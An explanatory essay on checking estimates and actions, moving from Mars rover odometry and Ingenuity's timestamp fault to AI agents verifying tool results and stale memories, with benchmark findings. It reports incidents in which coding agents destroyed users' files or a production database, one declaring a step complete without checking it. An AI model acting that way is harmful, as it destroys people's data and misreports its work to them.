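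In the rovers' second year, Opportunity was making long drives across open plains, mostly without visual odometry, when it ran into a sand ripple that the team later named Purgatory. Its wheels turned far enough to cover 50 metres, but its tracks in the ripple were only about 2 metres long. Wheel odometry could not detect the problem because the wheels were turning normally.

Getting out took 39 Martian days. The engineers commanded 2 metres of driving at a time and used visual odometry to check whether the rover had moved. Often it had moved only about a millimetre. The sand had too few distinctive points for this, so they aimed the cameras at the rover's own tracks. Once the rover was free, they initially limited blind drives on sand to 5 metres. At the end of each, the rover measured its movement over a 20-centimetre step and stopped if it had slipped too much. These slip checks halted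 several later drives before the wheels dug in, and the rover could continue the next day.

### When the camera follows the wrong object

On its 235th Martian day, Opportunity had its cameras pointed at two small rocks that were far apart. The software found some points on the rocks but more on the rover's own shadow. The shadow moves with the rover, so a program that mistakes it for part of the ground will calculate that the rover has hardly moved. The software discarded points that were inconsistent with the rest, but this did not help because the points on the shadow were more numerous and consistent with each other. As a result, it calculated the wrong position after the rover drove forward.

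The wheels also turned at Purgatory while the camera showed almost no movement, but in that case the camera was right. A large innovation means that a prediction and an observation disagree, and engineers need other evidence, such as the picture itself, to tell which is wrong.

The drivers began to allow for the shadow when planning where to point the cameras. A software update in February 2005 also let them set limits on each correction, including how far it could move the rover's position, how much it could change the rover's tilt, and how far it could depart from a straight slide downhill. The software rejected any correction that broke one of these limits.

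### Perseverance and the map

The Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, processes images faster and can use visual odometry while driving at close to its top speed. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the rover had driven more than 42 kilometres and had used visual odometry for over 99 percent of that distance, with a success rate of 99.83 percent.

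Many of the failures included in that average were clustered. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry failed 34 times. This stretch was less than 0.2 percent of the distance the rover had driven, but it accounted for 42 percent of all failures. The threshold that Sinopoli and colleagues derived assumes that losses are independent, so it is a poor guide when they cluster like this. On the third drive, the planners switched off the usual response to failures and required only one successful check every 20 metres. They knew that the rover could free itself even after spinning its wheels for 20 metres without moving, and the ground had proved firm.

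Visual odometry also accumulates error, because it measures movement from one pair of pictures to the next and its small errors add up just as errors from the wheels do. It corrects for wheel slip but not for the accumulated error in the rover's estimated position on the map. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive of 656 metres over three Martian days during which the uncertainty in position grew from zero to 33 metres. As this uncertainty grows, the rover's software enlarges the areas that planners have marked as dangerous, to keep the rover safe. The enlarged areas can close off a safe but narrow passage, which ends the drive early.

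Until 2026, specialists on Earth had to reset the uncertainty in the Perseverance rover's position by matching its pictures to images taken from orbit, which could take a day or more. JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, announced in *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) that Perseverance could now do the matching itself. The rover takes pictures in every direction, its software combines them into a view from above, and a program searches the orbital map for the best match, which takes about two minutes. In tests on pictures from 264 earlier stops, 99 percent of the program's positions were within 0.93 metres of those that specialists had found, according to Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*.

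On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, Perseverance used this method to correct its position in normal operations for the first time. The correction moved the estimate by 1.27 metres and reduced the radius of uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. The innovation was well within the earlier uncertainty, so it was not a cause for concern.

The program runs on a processor that engineers built into the rover to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is much faster than the rover's main computers but has little protection against radiation, and some of its memory is faulty. The main computer therefore accepts a new position only if two runs agree within set tolerances, initially 10 centimetres. Nash and colleagues also set a maximum size for the correction and minimum scores for confidence in the match. On 2 February, the first run failed because of a corrupted image, and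 the next two gave identical answers.

The original plan was to run the program once a day, after all driving had finished. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) quotes Mark Maimone, a deputy team chief for the rover's operations, as saying that the newest software lets Perseverance check its position against orbital maps during a drive. By October 2026, the rover had driven 45.22 kilometres, more than any other vehicle on the Moon or Mars (collectSPACE, *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world*, 2026).

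### Ingenuity's sixth flight

Ingenuity, a small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, made its sixth flight on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains what made the aircraft sway in mid-flight. The plan was to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres south-west at 4 metres a second, take pictures on a short leg south, then fly another 50 metres and land.

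Ingenuity calculated its position, speed and tilt from an inertial measurement unit, and its control system reacted to the result 500 times a second. Without correction, such calculations soon become inaccurate. For example, a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration would put the position out by 12.5 centimetres after five seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Ingenuity therefore corrected its estimate using a camera that photographed the ground 30 times a second. For each picture, the software read the time it was taken, predicted where known ground features should have appeared at that moment, and corrected the estimate using the difference between their predicted and actual positions in the picture.

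About 54 seconds into the flight, a fault lost one picture and gave every later picture the wrong timestamp. The missing picture alone would have done little harm, since the next correction was due a thirtieth of a second later.

Suppose a picture shows the ground below the 100-metre mark, but its timestamp is a tenth of a second late. If the helicopter is flying at 4 metres a second, the software predicts the view from 100.4 metres and finds an error of 40 centimetres, even though its estimate was correct. Tilting causes further false errors, so a movement made in response to one can create another. If the helicopter is tilting at 20 degrees a second, its angle changes by 2 degrees in a tenth of a second, which shifts the camera's view of the ground by about 35 centimetres from a height of 10 metres.

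Ingenuity used pictures with the wrong times and swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, until shortly before landing. Losing more pictures would have been less dangerous, because a missing observation leaves the predicted estimate unchanged and increases its uncertainty. A wrongly dated observation moves the estimate away from the truth while the filter's calculated uncertainty shrinks.

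The helicopter survived partly because its designers had given the control system a wide stability margin, so it could tolerate large errors, including errors in timing. The rotors, motors and power supply also coped with the extra demand. The software was designed to ignore the camera during the last part of every descent, to keep the estimate smooth. Without the wrongly timestamped pictures, Ingenuity stopped swinging, levelled out and landed about 5 metres from its target. An open-loop estimate, made without camera corrections, was accurate enough for those last moments but would not have been for the whole flight.

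NASA later suspected that taking colour pictures had triggered the fault. Ingenuity took none on its next two flights. The broadcaster KRDO reported that a planned software update would let the helicopter detect and correct wrong timestamps.

### How much an observation should count

A correction improves an estimate only if the software matches the observation to the right object, compares it with the prediction for the time it was made, and weights it according to its accuracy. In a Kalman filter, this weight depends on R, the covariance of the measurement noise, which engineers usually set from tests of the sensor.

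Suppose the rover on its track has a predicted position with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Its sensor has a standard deviation of 6 metres, but an engineer has entered 0.5. The gain should be 0.1, but the filter calculates 0.94 and moves the estimate almost all the way to the reading. The new estimate has a true standard deviation of 5.6 metres, so ignoring the sensor would have been more accurate. The filter calculates this standard deviation as 0.5 metres.

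The opposite mistake, overstating the sensor's error, wastes good information. If the sensor has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres but the engineer enters 6, the estimate's typical error falls only from 2 metres to 1.8, when it could have fallen to 0.5.

An engineer can detect both mistakes from a record of innovations. With the inaccurate sensor, the filter predicts innovations with a standard deviation of 2.1 metres, but the actual figure is 6.3. With the accurate sensor, it predicts 6.3 metres and the actual figure is 2.1. A single reading is not enough to detect this difference reliably, but a few dozen usually are, and the engineer can then adjust R to fit.

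## Checking whether an action had its intended effect

When the rover Opportunity was stuck in the sand at Purgatory, its wheel odometry recorded distance the rover had not travelled. Software agents similarly assume their actions worked when they send a command and continue without checking the result.

An agent that assumes its action had the intended effect is usually right, because most actions work. If the action failed, the agent's belief was never correct, whereas a stale belief was correct once. For example, a tenant's memory of last week's bank balance is stale if money has gone out since, and its age gives some indication of whether it is still right. But if the tenant sends the rent and writes "paid" in a notebook when the bank has rejected the transfer, the note is wrong from the start, so its age doesn't help. To judge whether the note is right, the tenant needs to know how often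 transfers fail or check the account.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A precondition must be true before an action for the action to work as intended, and a postcondition should be true afterwards. If an agent copies a file to a backup drive, the preconditions are that the file exists and the drive has room for it. The postcondition is that the drive holds a file with the same contents.

Planning programs have used preconditions since Fikes and Nilsson's work in 1971. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) applies them to agents that operate programs through the screen. Before each action that would change something, a separate model estimates the probability that the action should not run now, and the software blocks the action if that probability reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more bad actions but also more good ones.

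Ordinary code can check many preconditions without a language model. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs. Of the agent's 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 relied on something false, usually a file path that didn't exist or a piece of Python code that wasn't available under that name. When the agent recovered from such a failed command, it typically needed three steps, but in 30 percent of cases it never retried the command. The runs came from an existing public collection, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

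The detector identifies which facts a command depends on and looks them up before the command runs, which takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds. In tests, 94 percent of its warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72 percent of the false assumptions.

An agent can test a postcondition by reading back what it has just written, which programmers call a read-after-write check. Agents often skip this check. *Soteria* (2026) reports that an agent using Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule about checking its work in 21 of 43 tasks on the Toolathlon benchmark. In one task, it made only two tool calls, one to fetch a list of experiments and one to write a results file. It never looked at the template in its workspace or read the results file back. The file may still have been right, since an agent can break such a rule without failing the task.

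A check can also pass when the action has only partly worked, if its postcondition is too weak. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that when an agent adds an invoice to a database, the new row can exist but lack required fields, so the check should compare the invoice number and amount as well. Software cannot work out such conditions from the tool call alone, so an engineer has to write them for each task.

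An action can also meet its postcondition and do damage elsewhere. A reply in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, explains that incorrect quotation marks around a folder's path can make a Windows delete command start at the top of the drive and erase far more than that folder. Checking only that the folder was gone would not reveal the other deletions.

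### What a success message shows

A tool's success message is often evidence of something other than the effect the agent wanted. In the harness that *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes, a success mark after a mouse click means only that the click reached the stated point on the screen, and the button there may have done nothing. The harness therefore returns a new screenshot of the window with the mark, and a later step reads any saved file back from the disk.

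*ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that checks tool calls before and after they run. Of its rejections, 6.3 percent involved a success code with an empty result. But an empty result may be correct when a search has no matches, so a check has to allow for that.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues distinguish what a tool reports from what it does, and list four ways in which a call can go wrong:

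- The server carries out the action, but the connection times out before the reply arrives.
- The change takes place, but a read soon afterwards returns the old value.
- Only part of the action takes effect, sometimes with a success code.
- The action fails because another program has changed the data since the agent last looked.

In the first case, the agent sees an error although the action worked. If the action was a payment and the agent tries again, it pays twice. Checking first usually prevents this, but a check made too soon can mislead. Large databases keep several copies of their data, and a new value takes time to reach all of them.

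Suppose 98 percent of writes succeed, but an immediate read still returns the old value after 10 percent of the successful ones. Out of 1,000 writes, the old value appears after 20 failed writes and 98 successful ones, so an old value means the write failed only 17 percent of the time. If the agent waits until only 0.1 percent of successful writes still show the old value, that figure rises to 95 percent.

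Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose a check with three possible results: the change happened, it didn't, or it is too early to tell. The software retries only if the check finds that the change didn't happen. It also attaches the same identifying key to each attempt, so that a server that supports such keys can ignore duplicates. In 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, the half that used this method had significantly fewer duplicate actions than the other half and about the same rate of task success. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, though, because the agent in the other runs was prompted to retry without checking.

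### The Gemini CLI file loss

Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works by typing commands, reportedly destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta on 21 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Gupta is a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

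WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's account, and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, adds details from the transcript:

1. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran "mkdir", the command that creates a folder. According to Gupta the command failed, but the agent continued as though the folder existed.
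3. It ran "move" to send the files to the new folder.
4. It listed the original folder, found no files in it and declared this stage complete.

Gupta then looked for the new folder and couldn't find it. When he asked the agent to undo the move, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed, and finally told him it had lost his data.

Gupta's explanation depends on how Windows handles a move to a folder that doesn't exist. If a user moves notes.txt to "project" and no folder has that name, Windows renames the file to "project". If the user then moves plan.txt to "project", plan.txt replaces the first file. After a hundred such moves, only the last file remains.

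The loss is better established than this explanation. Readers in a Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, noted that Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works" and had used AI for the analysis. The agent had used a single "move" command with an asterisk to move all the files at once. One reader wrote that Windows gives an error if the destination for such a command doesn't exist, while another wrote that Windows creates the folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, but no such file appeared in the log.

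The official documentation doesn't settle whether the files overwrote one another. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, the agent's commands on Windows go through cmd.exe, the traditional Windows command line. The built-in help for its "move" command, reproduced on CodeProject, mentions a new name only for moving a single file. Microsoft's page on the command, which Gupta's analysis cites, doesn't describe the behaviour he relies on, and says that "move" normally asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. The files could therefore have overwritten one another if they moved one at a time and nothing asked for confirmation, but nobody in these accounts reproduced this.

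If the folder was missing, the agent could have prevented the loss, however "move" behaved, by listing the folder after running "mkdir". An error would have shown that the folder didn't exist while all the files were still in place.

The agent checked only the original folder, which would be empty whether the files had arrived or been destroyed. If it had been 95 percent sure that they had arrived, seeing the empty folder should have left it 95 percent sure. A useful check must give different results depending on whether the action worked.

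### Terraform and the deleted database

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, lost the production database its students were using while working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He recounted the incident step by step in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

Grigorev manages his servers with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure. It works with three states:

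- The desired state is what should exist. Engineers describe it in configuration files.
- The recorded state is what Terraform has on record as existing, with an identifier for each item. It keeps this in a state file.
- The actual state is what exists in the cloud account.

To make a plan, Terraform normally queries the cloud provider about every resource in the state file and compares the results with the configuration. It doesn't search the account for resources missing from the state file.

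Grigorev had a new laptop and wanted to add a second website. Claude Code advised him to give the site a separate Terraform project, but he reused the existing one to save money. He thought his state file was in online storage, but it was on his old computer. On the new laptop, Terraform therefore had an empty record and treated the whole course platform as missing.

| Command | Desired state | Recorded state | Actual state | Effect |
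|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apply" on the new laptop | Course platform and new website | Nothing | Course platform | Starts to create about 100 items, mostly duplicates |
| "destroy" after the old state file arrives | Nothing | Course platform | Course platform and any remaining duplicates | Deletes the course platform |

Grigorev had expected five or six new items, so a plan for a hundred was a strong sign that something was wrong. But he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, and it started creating the items before he could react. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new items, and to show him a list first.

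While it did so, Grigorev fetched the state file from his old computer in a zip archive. Claude Code unpacked the archive into the folder that Terraform was using, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then suggested running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, instead of deleting the remaining duplicates one by one. Grigorev saw the command and let it run because he thought the file still listed only the duplicates.

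The command reached the real database because the restored file recorded the actual state more accurately than the empty one. Grigorev's belief about the file had been right until the archive replaced its contents. He had also assumed that the clean-up had finished, which is why he told Claude Code about the archive, and he later said he could have checked. Terraform can list everything "destroy" would delete without deleting it, and that list would have included the production database.

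Grigorev expected to restore the database from the previous night's backup, but Amazon Web Services had deleted the backups along with it. Amazon still had a hidden copy, but its staff took 24 hours to make it available. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude for running a command he had allowed. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He has since turned on deletion protection, moved the new website to its own Terraform project and arranged a nightly backup that does not depend on the database or Terraform.

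### Comparing desired and actual state repeatedly

Some infrastructure software checks the effects of its actions by running a reconciliation loop. It observes the actual state, compares it with the desired state, acts to reduce the difference, and then observes again. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, works this way. If an engineer asks for three copies of a web server, Kubernetes counts the running copies. If it finds two, it starts another and keeps counting. The next count reveals a shortage whether an earlier start command failed or a copy crashed later.

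Drift detection makes the same comparison but only reports the differences. (Here "drift" means that someone or something has changed the actual state, not that an estimate has become less accurate.) Drift detection suits changes that a person should judge. If an engineer doubles a server's capacity by hand during an emergency, a reconciliation loop still set to the old capacity would undo the change, while drift detection would report it and leave the decision to a person.

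Both methods need a steady supply of observations. Suppose a company has 2,000 items in the cloud and each query takes 0.2 seconds. The queries take almost seven minutes if run one after another, or 40 seconds if run ten at a time. Either way, a comparison every ten minutes requires 288,000 queries a day, and cloud providers limit how many they will answer. Comparing less often leaves faults in place for longer. A loop can also act on an outdated count and start one copy too many, for the same reason that a read immediately after a write can be misleading.

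Reconciliation corrects failed actions but not wrong goals. The "destroy" command makes the desired state empty, so a reconciliation loop given that goal would also have deleted Grigorev's database. Terraform's drift detection wouldn't have detected that the record was missing from the new laptop, because it checks only the items in the state file.

### Checking before steps that cannot be undone

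Checking the result of every action slows the agent down, because it may double the number of tool calls and a language model has to process each result.

Some checks save more time than they take. When Shan and colleagues ran their detector during 79 tasks, it cut running time by 15.8 percent and text processed by 11.8 percent without reducing the number of tasks solved. They had picked tasks in which the agent was known to make false assumptions, so the average saving over all tasks would be smaller. In the Toolathlon comparison, the agent made 281 writes and 685 reads without *Soteria*, and 62 writes and 658 reads with it. *Soteria* also changes how the agent plans, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

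Other checks are slow, such as waiting for a new value to reach every copy of a database. Whether a slow check is worth the time depends partly on whether the agent can undo a mistake. Gupta lost nothing when "mkdir" failed, because the agent could have created the folder later. The "move" command caused the damage because it relied on the folder being there.

An agent can leave many reversible steps unchecked as long as it checks that they had their intended effect before it does something irreversible. For example, an agent that edits twenty program files can test them together at the end if it has saved the earlier versions. But an agent that is replacing a database should confirm that the new one contains the same records before it deletes the old one, because it may not be able to recover missing records afterwards.

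Tool designers can also make mistakes easier to catch. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes a clean failure, in which an action doesn't take effect, from a silent failure, in which it takes effect in the wrong way. An instruction to insert text after line 12 of a file fails silently if line 12 has moved. If the agent also has to quote the line it expects to find there, the software can reject the instruction when the line doesn't match.

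A harness can enforce a check instead of relying on the agent to remember it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a rule that blocked every write until the agent had logged a successful verification. An agent using DeepSeek-v4-Pro made 4.3 percent of its writes too early without the rule, and none of 467 with it. The agent completed 49.0 percent of its tasks with the rule and 46.2 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

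Asking a person to approve dangerous commands is less reliable if they share the agent's wrong belief. In the comments on Alexey Grigorev's newsletter, a reader asked whether the database would still have been lost if a safeguard had intervened before any deletion. The reply, evidently from Grigorev, was "Most likely", because he had seen the "destroy" command and been fine with it. An approval request would have been useful only if it had shown him a current list of what the command was about to delete.

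## Stored facts that expire without notice

An agent can confirm that an action worked and still be wrong about the result a week later. Many agents store what they learn in one session, or continuous stretch of work, for use in the next, but they observe nothing in between. If a shop raises a price or a contact changes phone number during that time, nothing in the agent's memory shows that the stored fact is out of date. A model can also give an outdated fact from its training data if it answers without searching for recent events.

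### Age, staleness and contradiction

An agent can easily measure how long ago it recorded a fact, but some facts change much faster than others. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) describes a system that learns a shelf life for each kind of fact from how often new values replace old ones. For a patient with melanoma, a skin cancer, it gives 4 days for blood pressure, 98 days for the treatment, and 3,847 days for whether the tumour has a mutation in the BRAF gene. If each kind of fact changes at a constant rate and its shelf life is the average wait for a change, yesterday's blood pressure reading has a 22 percent chance of being out of date, while a BRAF result from a hundred days ago has less than a 3 percent chance.

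If two stored facts cannot both be true at the same moment, at least one of them is stale or was wrong from the start. Such a contradiction is a useful warning, but a stale fact may not contradict anything else in memory. If a contact's phone number changes and nobody tells the agent, its memory holds only the old number and remains consistent.

### Why a silent change leaves the memory untouched

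Many memory systems revise a stored fact only when new information arrives. Graphiti, a system that Murshed (2026) tested in *StaleBench*, marks an old fact as invalid when a new statement contradicts it. This can work when a user announces a new phone number, but if the number changes in a database and nobody mentions it, the system has no new statement to compare with the old one.

Storing probabilities doesn't help unless the system also adjusts them as time passes. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each stored conclusion a probability that changes only when a new observation arrives. A conclusion that hasn't been updated for a long time ranks lower in search results, but its probability stays the same. They call the time since the last update "staleness", although it measures age. In Bayes filter terms, their system has a correction step but no prediction step.

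A prediction step would make the agent less sure of an old phone number, but the agent would still have to look up the new one.

### The StaleWorld experiment

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) measures how much damage silent changes do. Its StaleWorld benchmark has 787 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps, such as Spotify, Gmail and the payment service Venmo. In each task, the agent must either answer a question, such as which song in a playlist the user has played most, or take an action, such as paying the contact with a certain phone number.

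An agent attempts each task six times. The apps reset before each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory. Every task has a stable world, where the data stays the same throughout, and a changed world, where it differs from the fourth attempt onwards. The change in the changed world is chosen to alter the right answer or the right recipient, and the agent isn't told about it. There are 3,608 worlds in all, including some with only irrelevant changes.

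Agents with a memory tend to improve as they repeat a task, so a simple comparison of success before and after the change would understate the damage. Ren and Zhang therefore calculate a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the trend in the stable world:

effect = (after − before, changed world) − (after − before, stable world)

"Before" is the average success rate over the first three attempts and "after" is the average over the last three. The researchers calculate the effect for each task and average the results.

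When an agent retrieved its notes from earlier attempts and relied on them without checking, its success rate fell from 0.784 to 0.184 (−0.600) in the changed worlds and rose from 0.786 to 0.834 (+0.048) in the stable worlds. The effect of the silent change is therefore −0.600 − 0.048 = −0.648, a loss of about 65 percentage points.

The table compares this agent with one that has no memory and one that uses the researchers' remedy, derivation certificates. A certificate stores the facts behind an answer, and the agent re-reads those facts before reusing the answer. The success rates and costs are for 700 of the tasks. Cost combines app queries, language model calls and the amount of text processed.

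| Agent | Success in attempts 4–6, stable worlds | Success in attempts 4–6, changed worlds | Effect of the change | Wrong-target actions after the change | Cost per success, changed worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.724 | 0.689 | −0.028 | 1 | 219 |
| Retrieval without checking | 0.834 | 0.184 | −0.648 | 143 | 379 |
| Derivation certificates | 0.807 | 0.706 | −0.097 | 1 | 163 |

After the change, the agent that relied on unchecked notes did far worse than an agent with no memory. In all 1,260 attempts where its stored answer was out of date, it gave that answer.

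The wrong-target actions, which the agent could not undo, come from 849 attempts at tasks that required an action, such as a payment or a text message. The agent with unchecked notes also completed more of these tasks correctly than the agent with no memory, 43 percent against 37, because its notes helped with the parts that had not changed. A ranking by success rate alone would have put the agent with unchecked notes first. But across all tasks, most failures without memory came from running out of steps, which is much less harmful than paying the wrong person.

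### Re-reading the facts behind an answer

A derivation certificate is a list of the facts that determined an answer, along with the queries that fetched them. Ren and Zhang's system uses it as follows:

1. After the agent completes a task, the software saves the answer or the recipient together with its certificate.
2. When the task comes up again, the software checks that the saved answer follows from the saved facts. This catches corrupted or planted notes before any query runs.
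3. It repeats the queries in the live apps and compares the results with the saved values.
4. If every value matches, the software reuses the answer. It can answer a question without calling the language model. For an action, the agent still has to act, since last week's payment doesn't settle this week's bill, but it already knows whom to pay.
5. If any value differs, the agent solves the task from scratch. If it succeeds, the software saves a new certificate.

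Suppose a user asks the agent to send $20 to the contact at 555-0142. On the first attempt, the agent finds that the number belongs to Ana, contact 17, and pays her. The certificate records that 555-0142 leads to contact 17 and to Ana's payment address. Before the fourth attempt, somebody reassigns the number to Ben, contact 23.

An agent that relies on its note skips the contacts app and pays Ana. With a certificate, the software looks up 555-0142 again, gets contact 23 instead of 17 and rejects the note. The agent then works out the recipient from scratch, pays Ben and saves a new certificate. On the fifth attempt the lookup matches, so the agent can pay Ben without repeating that work.

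StaleWorld counts Ben as the right recipient because the instruction identifies the payee by number. A real user might have meant Ana without knowing that her number had changed. The certificate would show that something had changed, but the agent would have to ask the user who should get the money.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, uses a similar check. According to *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026), the assistant stores each fact about a project with references to the lines of code that support it. For example, it might store a rule that a version number must match in three files, with a reference to the relevant line in each. Before using the rule, the agent re-reads those lines on the branch it is working on. If they contradict the memory, its instructions encourage it to store a corrected version.

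GitHub planted false memories in test projects and reported that its agents consistently found the contradictions, but gave no figures. In a separate trial, developers accepted 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83 percent when it had none. The trial compared checked memories with no memories, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checking.

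### What the certificates guarantee

An exact certificate includes every fact that determines the answer. If none of those facts has changed, the answer must still be right, whatever else has changed. For a question about a text note, the certificate can store a digital fingerprint of the text, a short code that will almost certainly differ after any edit.

In the experiment, the software rejected all 537 outdated certificates on the first attempt after the change. It reused 4,615 saved results without accepting a stale one. When only irrelevant data changed, it raised no false alarms in 3,271 checks. However, Ren and Zhang had written the checks by hand and had confirmed before the experiment that each one would reject the outdated answer in its changed world. The perfect scores therefore show that the system works when its checks are right, but not how easily an engineer could write such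 checks without knowing what will change.

Exact certificates can also require many queries. The answer to "Which song have I played most?" depends on every song in the library. Ren and Zhang's partial certificate, which needs fewer queries, stores the full list of songs but only the top three play counts. Suppose these counts are 90, 80 and 75, and a song in fortieth place jumps from 12 plays to 95. The list and the three stored counts are unchanged, so the check passes and the agent names the wrong song. Ren and Zhang created 18 such cases, and the partial certificate caught none. A certificate that covered every item caught all 18 but took an average of 27.6 queries instead of 8.8.

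For 87 of the tasks, the researchers had the language model write the checks instead of writing them themselves. After the change, the agent using these checks succeeded in 55.9 percent of attempts, compared with 55.2 percent with no memory and 36.8 percent with unchecked notes. Its success rate was barely better than with no memory, but it cost 23 percent less per success. Three of 37 outdated certificates passed on the first attempt after the change because the check had left out a fact that mattered.

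Most StaleWorld tasks come from a small number of templates, and the agent sees the same instruction six times. To test whether this repetition affected the results, Ren and Zhang reworded the instructions for 56 tasks and mixed the notes for all of them in one memory. Success with unchecked notes still fell from 0.917 in the stable worlds to 0.256 in the changed ones, so repeated wording doesn't explain the drop. With certificates, success fell only from 0.881 to 0.798. All the language models were fairly small, and the simulated apps had no network delays or other users editing data while the agent worked.

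The researchers also decided when the changes happened, so the experiment shows how much a change affects success but not how often changes occur. In the table, the success rate of unchecked notes is 0.110 higher than that of no memory when nothing has changed and 0.505 lower when something has. By a rough estimate, unchecked notes therefore do better than no memory overall until about 18 percent of tasks have changed. Certificates overtake unchecked notes at about 5 percent. Both thresholds would be lower if a payment to the wrong person counted as worse than an ordinary failure.

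### Facts about people

An agent can re-read a database or a line of code, but it can't look up a person's plans or tastes in the same way. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot checks facts about a project against the code, but uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a user's preference still applies. Its only evidence may be what the user has said, and people seldom mention that an earlier remark is out of date.

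Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether language models notice such changes. They use the term "implicit conflict" for cases where a user's later remark makes an earlier one obsolete but the user doesn't point this out. In the simpler type, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one fact undermines another. For example, a user who said they cycle to work every day later mentions a broken leg, which should affect any advice about this week's commute.

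The benchmark has 400 scenarios, which language models wrote and human experts reviewed. Each hides the two remarks among unrelated conversations totalling up to 150,000 tokens, then tests the model with three questions:

- One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- One assumes that it does, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
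- One mentions neither remark but depends on the current situation, such as a request for a commuting plan.

Each pair in the table gives the percentage correct for conflicts about the same fact, then for propagated conflicts.

| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Has to apply the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
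| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Models did worst when the question assumed the old fact was still true. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but usually complied with a request that assumed the same fact still held. Models were also less likely to act on a change than to acknowledge it, and they did worse on propagated conflicts.

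LightMem, an existing memory system, found the new remark for 77.5 percent of the questions that assumed the old fact, but the model still answered 99 percent of those wrongly, so poor retrieval was not the main cause of the wrong answers. When LightMem stored a new remark, it often found the old one nearby but marked only 3.3 percent of these old entries for an update.

CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own system, resolves the conflict when the new remark arrives. A language model decides whether to keep, retire or replace each related memory, or to mark the current fact as unknown. It also searches areas of the user's life that the change might affect, so when the user mentions moving house, it checks memories about commuting. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, although the model still often failed to apply the new fact. The system also relies on a list of life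 areas that the researchers wrote in advance.

Later systems have scored higher. *TRACE* (2026) reports about 90 percent with a Gemini model on two groups of propagated conflicts. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), a method that repairs draft answers raised the score under the benchmark's strict protocol from 0.686 to 0.736 but brought no gain on a harder set of cases.

Some of the expected inferences in *STALE* are debatable. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, so a good assistant might ask whether they have moved.

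### Expiry dates, versions and solving afresh

The simplest alternative to checking a stored fact is to give it an expiry date. Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days, and a successful check and use can restart the clock, according to VS Code's documentation. *Caching for the Future* (2026) has a language model estimate how perishable each memory is when the agent stores it. The memory's value then falls with age:

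value = starting value × e^(−perishability × age / time horizon)

With a time horizon of 10 days, a passing detail with a perishability of 0.9 keeps 41 percent of its value after 10 days, while a stable fact with a perishability of 0.05 keeps 95 percent.

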